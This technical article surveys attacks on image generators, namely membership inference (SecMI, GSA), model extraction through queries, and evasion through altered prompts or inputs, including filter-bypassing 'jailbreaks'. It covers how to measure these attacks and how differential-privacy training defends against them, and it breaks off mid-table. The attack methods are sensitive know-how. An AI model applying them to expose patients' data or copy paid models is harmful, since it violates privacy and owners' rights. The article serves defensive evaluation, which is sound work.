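# Defending image generators against membership inference, model extraction and evasion: what each kind of defence costs in image quality

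## Three attacks on image generators and three places to defend

An image generator is a neural network that produces new pictures after training on existing ones. Companies sell these pictures through websites and programming interfaces, hospitals make artificial scans to share with researchers, and photo editors use generators to repaint part of a photograph. These uses expose generators to three kinds of attack. In membership inference, an attacker uses the pictures to work out whose scans or photographs were in the training set. In model extraction, a customer trains a rival model on the pictures. In evasion, a doctored input makes the generator produce something it should not. Defences against all three exist, but most of them make the pictures worse or less varied, take more computing time, or can make training unstable.

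### How a generator makes an image

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator network and a discriminator. The generator network turns a latent code, a vector of random numbers usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution, into an image. The discriminator takes a real or generated image and returns a score for how real it looks. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to better separate real from generated images and adjusting the generator network so that its images score higher. Only the discriminator processes the training images. The generator network learns about them through the discriminator's gradients, and developers usually discard the discriminator after training. Bauer and Bindschaedler (2021) explain in *Generative Models for Security* that training stalls when either network becomes much better than the other, and that even a balanced pair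 can fall into mode collapse, where the model keeps producing the same few convincing images.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses an image into a narrow Gaussian distribution over latent codes, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from a code drawn from that distribution during training. The loss is the sum of the error in the rebuilt image and a penalty that keeps the encoder's distributions close to a single standard Gaussian. Because of the penalty, a code drawn at random from the standard Gaussian decodes into a plausible new picture. Users can also edit an existing picture by encoding it, changing the code and decoding the result, but this gives an attacker an input to tamper with.

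Diffusion models start from noise. In training, as Truong, Dang and Le (2024) set out in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, the developer mixes an image x₀ with Gaussian noise ε in proportions that depend on a timestep t:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The factor ᾱₜ falls towards zero as t grows, so at the last timestep only noise remains. The network predicts ε from xₜ and t, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and gradually removes the predicted noise, over 1,000 steps in one well-known design and fewer in later ones. Most current text-to-image systems are latent diffusion models, which denoise a compressed latent code, guided by a text prompt, and then use a VAE decoder to turn the clean code into the picture.

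### What each attacker wants, and from whom

Attackers differ in how much of the model they can see. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to diffusion models. A black-box attacker sees only finished images. A grey-box attacker also sees the intermediate result at each denoising step, and a white-box attacker also sees the weights and everything computed from them, including gradients. GANs and VAEs have no denoising steps, so *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) instead describes a "partial black-box" attacker, who may also know or choose the latent codes.

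A hospital might train a generator on scans from cancer patients and release synthetic scans. An attacker who already holds someone's scan wants to know whether it was in the training set, because membership would disclose the diagnosis of a patient who had no say in the release. This is membership inference, which researchers first used against classifiers. It differs from data extraction, which *MGE* (2026) describes as reconstructing the training examples themselves. Black-box access can be enough. In the simplest attack that Sun and colleagues describe, the attacker collects many synthetic scans and declares the real scan a member if its distance to the closest one is below a threshold. Plain images are close to many others even when they aren't members, so a refinement compares that distance with the distance to images from a second generator, trained on other data. With grey-box access,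 the attacker can check how well the model's denoising fits the scan at each timestep, since the errors tend to be smaller for members. With white-box access to a GAN that still has its discriminator, the attacker runs the scan through the discriminator and uses the score to judge membership.

The next case is a company that sells images through an interface, where the attacker is a customer who wants the model without paying to build it. The attack requires only black-box access. *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Hu and Pang, 2021) distinguishes accuracy extraction, which aims for a copy whose images match the target model's, from fidelity extraction, which aims for a copy whose images match the target's training set. Fidelity extraction is harder because the target never reproduces its training data perfectly, and for it Hu and Pang assumed an attacker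 who also had some of the real training images or the discriminator. For accuracy extraction, 50,000 generated faces were enough to make a close copy of a GAN trained on about 200,000 real ones.

An attacker can copy a text-to-image service by recording prompts with the images they produce and training an open model on the pairs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *RAPID* that OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and Stability AI all forbid this in their terms. But the terms are not a technical barrier, and an attacker's queries look much like any other customer's. The company bears most of the loss, though fidelity extraction also exposes the people behind the training data. Wei and colleagues wrote in 2025 that research on extracting diffusion models was lacking, and the 2026 defences discussed below have begun to fill that gap.

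The image-editing service faces evasion. When a user uploads a photograph, the service encodes it, edits the code and decodes the result. An attacker can alter the photograph slightly so that its latent code moves close to that of another picture, and the decoder then produces the other picture. The difficulty of this attack is less settled than that of attacks on classifiers. In an early study reviewed by Sun and colleagues, attackers targeting a VAE got only blur when they optimised for the final image. They succeeded when they optimised for the latent code, but needed heavier alterations than a classifier would require. In a later study, on a hybrid of VAE and GAN, optimising for the final image also gave good results.

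Prompts and latent codes are also inputs that an attacker can alter. Wei and colleagues report an attack in which changing five characters of a prompt substantially changed the images Stable Diffusion generated. Attacks through an encoder usually rely on its gradients, but an attacker with black-box access can tune a prompt by trial and error. The victim may be the customer who gets the wrong picture, or the person shown in the picture if the altered input gets forbidden content past a filter. Wei and colleagues classify bypassing a filter separately, as a "jailbreak", but it counts as evasion here because both cases involve altering an input at the time of use.

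Whether evasion is an attack depends on whose side you take. PhotoGuard, a tool that Wang and colleagues describe, alters a photograph so that editing models encode it wrongly. The editing service would call this evasion, but the photograph's owner would call it protection.

### Where a defence can act

A training-time defence changes the data, the loss, the gradients or the architecture before the developer releases the model. Once the model is finished, an input-side defence changes or refuses the latent code, prompt or image before the model processes it. An output-side defence changes, marks or limits the images that the model returns, for example by capping the number of images per customer.

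A defence's class depends on where the defender intervenes, which is not always where the effect appears. Three cases need clarifying.

Perturbing a latent code on the server changes the generator's input. Hu and Pang proposed that the server take two latent codes and return images from points on the line between them, so that a customer receives more similar images and learns less about the whole distribution. Sun and colleagues list this among defences for training data, but it leaves the served model's training set unchanged. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) also acts on the input. The server picks the starting noise so that similar prompts from different accounts get related noise, while the images within each account remain statistically independent. An attacker who spreads queries over hundreds of accounts then gathers less new information than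 the same number of independent images would provide.

Filtering synthetic images and then training a new model on the remainder is a training-time defence if the new model is the one released, because the filter has shaped its training data. If the hospital releases the filtered scans instead, the same filter is an output-side defence.

RAPID, a method by Wang and colleagues, fine-tunes the VAE decoder before deployment so that it adds a faint perturbation to every image, which makes the image poor training data. RAPID is a training-time defence because the defender changes the weights, even though the perturbation appears in the output. By the same rule, a watermark is a training-time defence if it is trained into the weights and an output-side defence if it is added to each finished image.

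The grid below gives one method for each cell that has one.

| | Training-time | Output-side | Input-side |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Membership inference** (hospital) | DP-SGD: clip each example's gradient and add noise | No established method | Prompt adjustment against memorised images |
| **Model extraction** (image seller) | RAPID: fine-tune the decoder to spoil copies | Gaussian noise on returned images | Semantic interpolation: vary chosen attributes, such as glasses or hair, through the latent code |
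| **Evasion** (editing service) | Double backpropagation: train a VAE to react less to small input changes | Safety checker, for forbidden content only | Latent Guard: detect banned concepts in the encoded prompt |

The cells are filled very unevenly. Every defence against membership inference in the overview by Sun and colleagues changes the training procedure, the architecture or the training set. The closest method to an output-side defence is a retrieval tool, mentioned by Wei and colleagues, that compares generated images with the training set and flags copies. It would catch a scan that the model reproduces outright, but it would probably miss an attack that exploits a slight closeness across thousands of images, because that attack needs no copy. The input-side entry is also a loose fit, because its designers wanted to stop a text-to-image model from reproducing training pictures,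 and reducing reproduction does not necessarily make membership hard to guess.

Output-side defences against evasion are also limited. A safety checker can block a forbidden picture, but it cannot detect when a permitted one differs from what the customer asked for. For extraction from diffusion models, Wei and colleagues list only watermarks as defences, which help to prove a theft afterwards but do not prevent it.

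Mohus and Li (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, reviewed 86 papers on models that train without labels and found a similar unevenness. Most attacks on GANs targeted privacy, while most attacks on autoencoders used crafted inputs. There were few defences other than differential privacy, which DP-SGD provides and which provably limits any one training example's influence.

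The choice of column also depends on who has access to the model. Input-side and output-side defences work only while the defender runs the model. If the hospital publishes the weights instead of the scans, anyone can skip the noise or the prompt filter, and only the defences the developer applied during training still protect the patients.

### Why defences for classifiers do not carry over

Much of the older work on these attacks concerns classifiers, which return a label and usually a confidence score. Many attacks use the score. Unusually high confidence in an image suggests that the classifier was trained on it, and a table of scores makes a classifier easier to copy. The obvious defence is to round the scores or return only the label. Most customers lose little by this, because they only wanted the label.

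A classifier can drop its scores without changing its labels, but a generator, as Hu and Pang point out, returns only images. It has no scores to round or hide. The attacker learns from the same images the customer pays for, so a defence that changes them changes the product. Some methods are claimed to do this without the customer noticing, but any loss of quality still has to be measured, typically with FID, a distance between the feature statistics of two sets of images.

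Watching for suspicious queries protects a plain GAN little better. The PRADA detector flags customers whose queries to a classifier follow an unnatural pattern, but a query to a GAN is just a random vector, and honest customers send the same kind. Hu and Pang's copies were about equally good whether the attacker drew the vectors from a Gaussian or a uniform distribution, which leaves the defender little to inspect apart from the number of queries. Text prompts give a detector more to inspect, but Diao and colleagues argue that an attacker with many accounts can make each account look ordinary.

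Activation clustering looks for malicious inputs by checking whether a network's hidden layers respond to them differently. Sun and colleagues report that when researchers tried it on an image-to-image generator with a planted backdoor, poisoned and normal inputs were hard to tell apart, and storing the hidden responses for 800 image pairs took 40 gigabytes. Mohus and Li class it as unsuitable for generative models, along with fine-pruning, which removes neurons that clean inputs do not use and then retrains the network.

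A GAN's discriminator does return a score, but the finished service doesn't need it, so the developer can keep it private or delete it. That blocks the direct attack, although an attacker can still train a substitute discriminator on the generator's images.

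## Measuring leakage, copying and image quality before any defence

The loss of image quality from a defence is the difference in quality between a model with the defence and an undefended baseline with the same architecture, data and training budget. The benefit is the difference in how well an attack works on the two models. Careless measurement of the baseline therefore makes every later comparison unreliable, and such mistakes are easy to make.

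### Image quality

To calculate FID, the evaluator runs the real and the generated images through an Inception network, a photograph classifier that turns each image into 2,048 numbers called features. The evaluator calculates the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features in each set, treats both sets as Gaussian, and works out

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

where r stands for real, g for generated, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The left-hand term grows when the average features differ. The trace term grows when their spread or correlations differ.

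With a single feature, the covariance is the variance. Suppose the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on that feature, and the generated images have mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The means contribute (0 − 1)² = 1, the spreads contribute 1 + 4 − 2√(1 × 4) = 1, and the FID is 2. A collapsed generator that makes the same exactly average picture every time would have mean 0 and standard deviation 0, giving an FID of 1.

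Readers need to know how an evaluator calculated an FID to interpret it, and the number of images matters a good deal. Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models*, compared two random sets of 10,000 images from the same collection and got an FID of about 7, although the true distance is zero. The covariance of the 2,048 features has about two million distinct entries, and the sampling error in them adds to the measured distance. An evaluator who uses 50,000 images for the baseline and 10,000 for the defended model will therefore report a loss of image quality that the defence did not cause.

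Resolution affects FID because the Inception network takes images of one fixed size, and shrinking a large image to fit hides flaws in its fine detail. Hu and Pang measured an FID of 3.40 for Progressive GAN, which can generate faces 1,024 pixels wide, but they trained it on faces reduced to 64 pixels, so the score doesn't show how good the larger faces would be. Distances computed with a different feature network are on a different scale and can't be compared with those from Inception.

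Comparing FID between models of different size or design also mixes the defence's effect with the model's. On the same photographs of churches, and with no defence, Hu and Pang measured an FID of 5.88 for Progressive GAN and 12.72 for another GAN, SNGAN. A developer who shrinks a model to make room for a defence therefore can't tell from the FID alone how much the defence affected image quality.

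FID does not penalise memorised images either. A generator that returned its training pictures unchanged would score almost perfectly against them. Duan, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?*, trained a diffusion model on 25,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection and held out another 25,000. The FID of its generated images was 9.66 against the training photographs and 9.85 against the held-out ones. Despite that tiny gap, the researchers' attack distinguished the training photographs from the held-out ones with an AUC of 0.881. FID can also err the other way, because a defence that stops a model from copying can raise its FID against the training set without taking away anything a customer wanted.

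Precision and recall address some of these gaps. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of the spheres drawn around real images in feature space, where each sphere extends to one of that image's nearest real neighbours. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside spheres drawn the same way around generated images. Blurry images lower precision, and a generator that stops producing rare cases has lower recall. An exact copy of a training image always counts as precise, so precision doesn't reveal memorisation either.

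Hu and Pang checked variety differently, by sorting image features into 30 groups. Their GAN underproduced the groups that were already rare in its training data, and copies of the GAN underproduced them even more. In a hospital's data, a rare group might be scans of an unusual tumour, which could be the reason for sharing the data.

Feature Likelihood Divergence penalises copying. The evaluator centres a Gaussian on each generated image in feature space, fits the widths to the training images, and measures how much probability the mixture of Gaussians gives to held-out images. If a generated image almost duplicates a training image, the fit makes its Gaussian extremely narrow, so it adds almost no probability elsewhere. The held-out images then get a lower probability, which raises the divergence. As with FID, lower is better.

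For text-to-image models, the CLIP score also measures the similarity between a generated image and its prompt. CLIP is a pair of networks that place images and captions in a shared feature space, where the similarity is computed. A model can have a good CLIP score and still produce nearly the same picture every time, so the score is best reported with recall.

### Two membership tests for diffusion models

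The simplest attack on a hospital's synthetic scans is to look for the generated image closest to a given scan, but this barely works on diffusion models. Duan and colleagues tested a version of it on their CIFAR-10 model, and it correctly classified 50.7% of images as training images or not, where guessing gets 50%. The standard tests assume the attacker has more access.

SecMI, which Duan and colleagues introduced, is a grey-box test. The tester starts from the image in question and adds noise up to about timestep 100 of 1,000. The noise comes from the model's own predictions and not from a random draw, so one image always leads to the same noisy version, x̃. Next the tester adds one more step of noise with the model and removes it again, which gives a slightly different version, x̃′. The score is the denoising error

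‖x̃′ − x̃‖²

and the tester declares the image a member if the score is below a threshold, since members tend to have smaller errors. With random noise the tester would have to average over many draws, but the deterministic version takes only 12 queries per image. Starting anywhere between timesteps 50 and 150 worked about equally well. Much later, too little of the image is left under the noise for memorisation to show.

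A stronger variant feeds the error at every pixel into a small neural network. The network must be trained on images whose membership the tester already knows. Duan and colleagues used a fifth of the members and a fifth of the held-out images for this.

GSA requires white-box access. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models*, argue that the loss alone misleads, because a complicated training image can have a higher loss than a plain image from outside. They use the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights θ:

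∇L = 2(ε_θ − ε)ᵀ ∇ε_θ

Here ε is the noise in the image and ε_θ is the model's prediction of it. The loss depends only on the difference between them, but the gradient also depends on how the prediction changes with the weights. Two images with equal losses can therefore have different gradients.

A gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, about 114 million in the smaller model that Pang and colleagues attacked. They reduce it in stages:

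1. Add noise to the image at ten evenly spaced timesteps and calculate the loss at each.
2. Work backwards from the losses to the gradients, and keep only the squared length of the gradient in each layer.
3. Train a classifier to separate members from non-members by these lengths.

The attacker gets training examples for the classifier from shadow models, which are trained on known images to imitate the target. GSA₁ averages the ten losses and calculates one gradient, while GSA₂ calculates a gradient at every timestep and then averages the gradients' lengths. On a text-to-image model with 250 million weights, extracting the gradients took nearly six hours with GSA₂ and less than two with GSA₁. In a trial on 5,000 images, searching for the most revealing timesteps instead of spacing them evenly raised the AUC from 0.981 to 0.992 but took nine times as long.

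GSA₁ reached an AUC of 0.999 against a model trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images for 400 epochs (passes through the training set). A classifier that used losses instead of gradients reached 0.909. The published figures for GSA and SecMI aren't directly comparable, because Duan and colleagues tested SecMI on a model with three times as many training images, and smaller training sets are easier to memorise.

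### Why AUC is not enough

AUC averages over every threshold an attacker could choose, including those that wrongly flag half the non-members as members. Few attackers would act on such results. TPR at 1% FPR measures how well an attack works for a cautious attacker. For example, if there are 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, an attack with a TPR of 0.239 at 1% FPR correctly flags 5,975 members and wrongly flags 250 non-members, so 96% of those it flags are members.

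Small differences in AUC can accompany large differences in TPR at low false-positive rates. On CIFAR-10, the neural-network variant of SecMI raised the AUC from 0.881 to 0.951 and the TPR at 1% FPR from 9% to 38%. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, on captioned Pokémon pictures and ran SecMI with and without the captions. Omitting the captions lowered the AUC from 0.891 to 0.860 but raised the TPR from 7.2% to 11.1%, so a defender who looked only at AUC would have judged the second result safer. The exact percentages are uncertain because the collection has only a few hundred pictures, and 1% of the non-members is only a handful.

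The 96% also depends on half the candidates being members. If an attacker screens 25,000 patients of whom only 250 were in the training set, the same attack correctly identifies about 60 of them and wrongly flags about 248 others, so fewer than one in five flagged patients are members. TPR and FPR remain the right figures for comparing defences because they don't change with the proportion of members, but the harm to patients also depends on that proportion.

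The tester must also set the threshold on one group of images and report results on another. Otherwise the threshold, or a trained classifier like the one in GSA, can fit chance features of those images.

### Copying and evasion

Hu and Pang measure both kinds of model extraction by the FID of the copy's images: to the target model's images for extraction accuracy, and to the target's training images for extraction fidelity. The names are awkward, because a lower number means a better copy, so a successful defence raises both. Without a defence, 50,000 generated faces gave these results:

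| Target model and its own FID | Attacker's model | Extraction accuracy | Extraction fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, 3.40 | Progressive GAN | 1.02 | 4.93 |
| Progressive GAN, 3.40 | SNGAN | 4.49 | 9.29 |
| SNGAN, 7.60 | Progressive GAN | 1.39 | 9.57 |
| SNGAN, 7.60 | SNGAN | 5.34 | 17.32 |

The attacker's choice of model strongly affects how well extraction works. A company that tested its defence only against SNGAN copies would overrate its protection, because those copies are weak. The target's own FID is a useful reference for extraction fidelity, since a copy that learns only from the target's images inherits the target's mistakes. Raising the number of images from 50,000 to 90,000 improved the best copy's extraction fidelity only from 4.93 to 4.44.

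Real training images help the attacker more. For an SNGAN copy of SNGAN, the extraction fidelity score, where lower means a closer copy, fell from 17.32 to 11.04 when the attacker also had 10% of the target's training set. With 30%, it fell to 7.89, which nearly matches the target. Extraction baselines should therefore be reported with the number of images the attacker collected, the model they trained and the amount of real data they had.

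Evasion also requires two measures. An editing service returns the picture g(x) when it encodes and decodes a photograph x without edits. The attacker adds an alteration δ to the photograph, and the tester limits the size of δ in advance. The attack's effect is the distance between the clean and attacked outputs, ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖. The clean reconstruction error is the distance between the clean output and the original photograph, ‖g(x) − x‖. Both are needed because a useless service that returned the same grey square for every photograph would have an attack effect of zero but a large reconstruction error.

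When the attacker wants a particular picture, the tester should also record the distance from the attacked output to that picture. A diffusion model's output varies with the starting noise even when nobody tampers with the input. The tester can use the same noise for the clean and attacked runs, or measure the distance between two clean runs with different noise and use that as the baseline.

### Do membership tests work on large pretrained models?

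Duan and colleagues also attacked the original Stable Diffusion, without fine-tuning. They used 2,500 images from LAION, the web collection the model was trained on, as members, and 2,500 photographs from COCO, a smaller collection of everyday scenes, as non-members. SecMI had an AUC of about 0.70 and a TPR of over 18% at 1% FPR, and they concluded that it works on models of this scale.

LAION and COCO pictures look different, so a classifier could tell them apart without using the generator, and the result might have little to do with membership. Dubiński and colleagues built a new test set, LAION-mi, to remove this difference. They took non-members from a part of LAION whose captions LAION's developers had translated into English, and discarded about three quarters of them as possible duplicates of training images. A simple classifier could still separate the captions of members and non-members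 with 90% accuracy, so they repeatedly trained classifiers and kept only members that looked like non-members. After three rounds, classifiers did little better than chance.

On LAION-mi, the best white-box attack tested reached a true-positive rate of 2.5% at a 1% false-positive rate, where guessing gives 1%. A black-box attack did worse than guessing. After the model was fine-tuned on Pokémon pictures, one of the same attacks reached 99.5%. These tests did not include SecMI or GSA, but other researchers soon tested both.

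*Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (Liang and You, 2024) introduces CopyMark, a benchmark built around three pretrained models. SecMI's AUC was between 0.50 and 0.52 on all three. GSA's classifier perfectly separated members from non-members among the images it was trained on, but did much worse on new ones. For Stable Diffusion, it identified 70% of members but also misclassified 27% of non-members as members, at a threshold meant to misclassify 1%.

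Liang and You also ran a blind baseline, a classifier that uses only the pictures, without querying the generator. With LAION members and COCO non-members, it identified 90% of new members and wrongly flagged 12% of non-members, which was better than SecMI did with access to the model. This is strong evidence that the early success came largely from the choice of pictures. When both groups came from LAION, the blind classifier identified 46% of members and wrongly flagged 39% of non-members. GSA's corresponding rates were 70% and 27%, so its results probably contain some real information about membership.

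Even a random split can need checking. For one of their models, Liang and You drew members and non-members from the same comic-image collection, yet the blind classifier flagged 42% of members and 31% of non-members. GSA did hardly better, flagging 57% and 42%. *FiMMIA* (2025) used simple image features to look for differences between members and non-members in several benchmarks. It found severe differences in most of them, but LAION-mi was mostly unaffected.

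Newer attacks suggest that a single image from a huge training set does leave a trace, but a weak one. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.66 on Stable Diffusion for an attack that varies the prompt. In *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026) measured an AUC of 0.571 for that attack on LAION-mi, 0.512 for SecMI and 0.602 for their own attack. At a 5% false-positive rate, their attack identified only 10% of members.

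Pooling weak traces over many images can produce a confident answer. The black-box attack passed an AUC of 0.95 on sets of 30 images. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) describes a related procedure for diffusion models, which scores every image in the suspect set and in a reference set known not to be in training, then tests whether the suspect set's mean score is significantly higher. The procedure needs many images, so an artist with a portfolio could use it but a patient with one scan could not. The reference set has to come from the same distribution as the suspect set. This matters even more than it does for single images, because pooling amplifies small differences in style as well as small traces of training.

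Nobody in this dispute has shown that fine-tuned or small models are safe. Cha and colleagues reached AUCs between 0.81 and 0.98 on fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion. SecMI was close to chance on several of these same models, so one failed test does not prove that a model is private. On the Pokémon pictures, Cha and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.538 for SecMI, while Duan and colleagues had reported 0.891. Differences in fine-tuning are a likely reason for the gap.

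Only the developer can set aside random images before training begins to serve as non-members in the test. A hospital should set them aside by patient, not by scan. If one patient's scans end up in both the training set and the held-out set, some non-members will closely resemble members and the test will understate the leak.

### A measurement sheet for the undefended baseline

Leakage depends heavily on how long the model trains. Pang and colleagues cite an earlier loss-based attack whose true-positive rate, at a 1% false-positive rate, rose from 5% after 200 epochs to 99% after 4,080. A defended model may therefore look private only because its training stopped early. Duan and colleagues found that the SecMI attack also worked much better without random mirroring of the training images, and somewhat better when they averaged the model's weights over training. A fair comparison requires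 the baseline and the defended model to share all these settings.

Results also vary by chance. Duan and colleagues found that SecMI's AUC varied by up to 0.05 across five random splits of the data, so a single run in which a defence lowers it by 0.03 is weak evidence that the defence works. Dubiński and colleagues found that some evaluation splits gave results almost ten times better than others, and they averaged over 100 random subsets. Repeating the evaluation takes little compute, but it doesn't replace retraining with different random seeds. For a small model, five training runs are a reasonable aim. Dubiński and colleagues estimated that training Stable Diffusion once costs $600,000, so at that scale a developer can realistically repeat only the fine-tuning.

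The sheet should include failed runs, because some defences stop a model from training at all, and an average over only the completed runs leaves those failures out.

| What to record | Measure | What to state and keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality | FID to training images and to held-out images; precision; Feature Likelihood Divergence | Number of images, resolution, feature network |
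| Variety | Recall; share of images from rare groups | The same settings as for quality |
| Match to prompt | CLIP score, for text-to-image models | Prompts, CLIP version |
| Membership leakage | Attack AUC and TPR at 1% FPR, for SecMI and GSA | Random held-out set; separate images for setting thresholds |
| Copying | Extraction accuracy and extraction fidelity | Images collected, attacker's model, attacker's real data |
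| Evasion | Distance between clean and attacked output; clean reconstruction error | Size limit on the alteration, starting noise |
| Time | Hours of training; seconds per generated image | Hardware, number of epochs |
| Memory | Peak use in training and in generation | Batch size, number format |
| Variation over random seeds | Mean and standard deviation of every row above | Number of training runs |
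| Failed runs | Runs that diverged, collapsed or needed a restart, out of all runs started | The definition of failure, fixed in advance |

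## Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how reliably any attack, including future ones, can tell whether an image was used in training, whereas membership tests cover only known attacks. Developers usually apply it by adding noise during training. This lowers image quality considerably, particularly for varied images, unless they start from a model already trained on public pictures.

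### What the guarantee limits

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that D contains one extra image. Training is random, because it starts from random weights and draws random batches, so each dataset can lead to many different models. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set O of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

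and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. (This ε is a privacy parameter and has nothing to do with the noise ε in a diffusion model.) A small ε means that the extra image barely changes the odds of any result.

The δ allows for a small chance that the limit fails. It must be well below 1/N, where N is the number of training images. A procedure that published each training image with probability δ would satisfy the definition, and with δ = 1/N it would expose one image on average. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) set δ to 1/(N log N), about 0.000002 for 45,000 images, in *DPImageBench*, a benchmark of twelve private image generators. They note that many earlier papers used 0.00001 regardless of dataset size.

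The limit on membership inference follows directly from the definition. An attacker examines the model and answers yes or no to the question of whether a scan was in the training set. Let O be the set of models for which the attacker answers yes. If the scan was in the training set, the probability of a yes is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR). If it wasn't, the probability is the false-positive rate (FPR). Substituting these into the definition gives

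TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

At a 1% FPR, ε = 1 allows a TPR of at most about 2.7%. In the earlier example of 25,000 patients with 250 members among them, that means about seven correct accusations and 248 wrong ones. The limit rises quickly, to 7.4% at ε = 2, 20% at ε = 3 and 55% at ε = 4. Above ε ≈ 4.6 it passes 100% and no longer limits anything. At ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000, so the inequality only constrains attacks with an FPR below one in 22,000. Applying the definition to the cases where the attacker answers no gives a second limit,

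TPR ≤ 1 − (1 − FPR − δ)/e^ε

but at ε = 10 and a 1% FPR this still allows a TPR of 99.996%. Together the two inequalities allow an attack AUC of up to 0.73 at ε = 1, so even a strict guarantee doesn't force an attack down to guessing.

The limit holds against an attacker with white-box access, unlimited computing power and a copy of every other training image. It also covers anything someone later computes from the model without reusing the private data, a property called post-processing. A hospital can therefore publish the weights, or as many synthetic scans as it likes, under the same ε.

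But the guarantee covers one image, and a patient may have several. Removing five scans takes five steps from one dataset to its neighbour, so if each scan has ε = 1, a patient with five scans has a guarantee of about ε = 5, which does not limit an attack's true positive rate at a 1% FPR. This matters for the medical results below, which come from Camelyon, a collection of small patches cut from large scans of lymph-node tissue, in which one patient can account for many patches. To protect patients, a hospital has to define D and D′ as differing by all of one patient's images, which requires more noise.

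### What is left at ε = 10

Researchers often report results at ε = 10. Gong, Li and colleagues (*From Easy to Hard++*, 2026) call this value a practical balance between privacy and quality, because raising ε further barely improved their images on two simple datasets. Their result is a reason not to use a higher ε, but it doesn't show that ε = 10 protects anyone's privacy.

The real leak is probably far smaller than the formula allows, since few attackers know every other training image, and the clipping and noise in private training both limit memorisation. To find out how much smaller, a developer who chooses ε = 10 relies on running attacks such as SecMI and GSA on the defended model and its undefended baseline, much like a developer with no guarantee at all. Gong and colleagues chose not to run attacks in their benchmark, partly because the proof already limits the leak and partly because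 suitable tests for image generators were lacking. The first reason is weak at ε = 10, though it is sound at ε = 1.

Tests can also reveal a mistake in the code or the proof. The benchmark left out DP-Promise, a diffusion method from 2024, because Gong and colleagues found what they believe is an error in its proof. Its designers had argued that diffusion training already adds noise to every image, so at late timesteps, where the noise is heavy, the gradients need no more. But the training loss also uses the exact noise n and the timestep t, and with these anyone can recover the image:

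x₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · n) / √ᾱₜ

Noise hides an image only if the rest of the calculation doesn't use the noise's value.

### One step of DP-SGD

The standard training method is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. The developer chooses a sampling rate q, a clipping length C and a noise level σ. Each step then works like this:

1. Put each training image in the batch independently with probability q. The size of the batch varies around an expected value B.
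2. Calculate the gradient gᵢ of the loss separately for each image i in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖), so that none is longer than C.
4. Sum the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
5. Divide by B, multiply by the learning rate η and subtract the result from the weights θ.
6. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

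Steps 3 to 5 amount to

θ ← θ − (η/B) · [Σᵢ clip(gᵢ) + N(0, σ²C²I)]

Clipping ensures that one image changes the sum by at most C. Without that limit, a very unusual image could change the sum by any amount, and no fixed level of noise would be sure to hide it. Random sampling also helps, because an image affects only the steps whose batches include it, and the attacker doesn't know which steps those are.

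For the running total, developers usually measure the cost of a step as a Rényi divergence γ, which expresses how far apart the possible results are with and without one image. It depends on a chosen order α > 1. The costs of successive steps add up, so T steps cost Tγ, and the total converts to

ε = Tγ + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

The software tries many values of α and keeps the smallest ε. In practice, the developer fixes ε, δ, the batch size and the number of steps, then searches for a σ that satisfies them.

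The noise added at each step can be larger than the signal. For CIFAR-10, the benchmark trained a diffusion model with 3.8 million weights for 1,830 steps at a batch size of 4,096. Every weight gets its own noise, so the total length of the noise is about σC√3,800,000, or 1,950σC. The clipped gradients could sum to a length of at most about 4,096C, and only if they all pointed the same way. At σ = 10, the noise would be nearly five times as long as the longest possible signal. The model still learns because the noise points in a new direction at each step and partly cancels out, while the signal accumulates.

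This is why large models do worse and large batches help. When Gong and colleagues enlarged one generator from 11.1 to 19.6 million weights, the accuracy of a classifier trained on its images fell from 78.2% to 76.0%. Quadrupling the batch size to 16,384 then raised the accuracy to 78.8%. The pattern isn't perfectly regular, since a model with 44.2 million weights reached 79.5% with either batch size.

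Diffusion models have an extra source of randomness, because the gradient for an image depends on a randomly drawn timestep and noise sample. DPDM (2023), the first method to train diffusion models with DP-SGD, reuses each image at several noise levels within a training step (32 in the benchmark). This makes the gradient less variable without using more of the privacy budget.

### Image quality without public data

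Gong and colleagues' 2026 comparison includes eight methods trained from scratch on only private images. The table gives the FID for four of them. DP-GAN trains a GAN with DP-SGD, and the other three train diffusion models. MNIST is a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits.

| Method | Weights, millions | CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 10 | MNIST, ε = 1 | MNIST, ε = 10 | Camelyon, ε = 1 | Camelyon, ε = 10 |
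|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-GAN | 5.6 | 187.5 | 138.7 | 57.0 | 30.3 | 132.2 | 66.9 |
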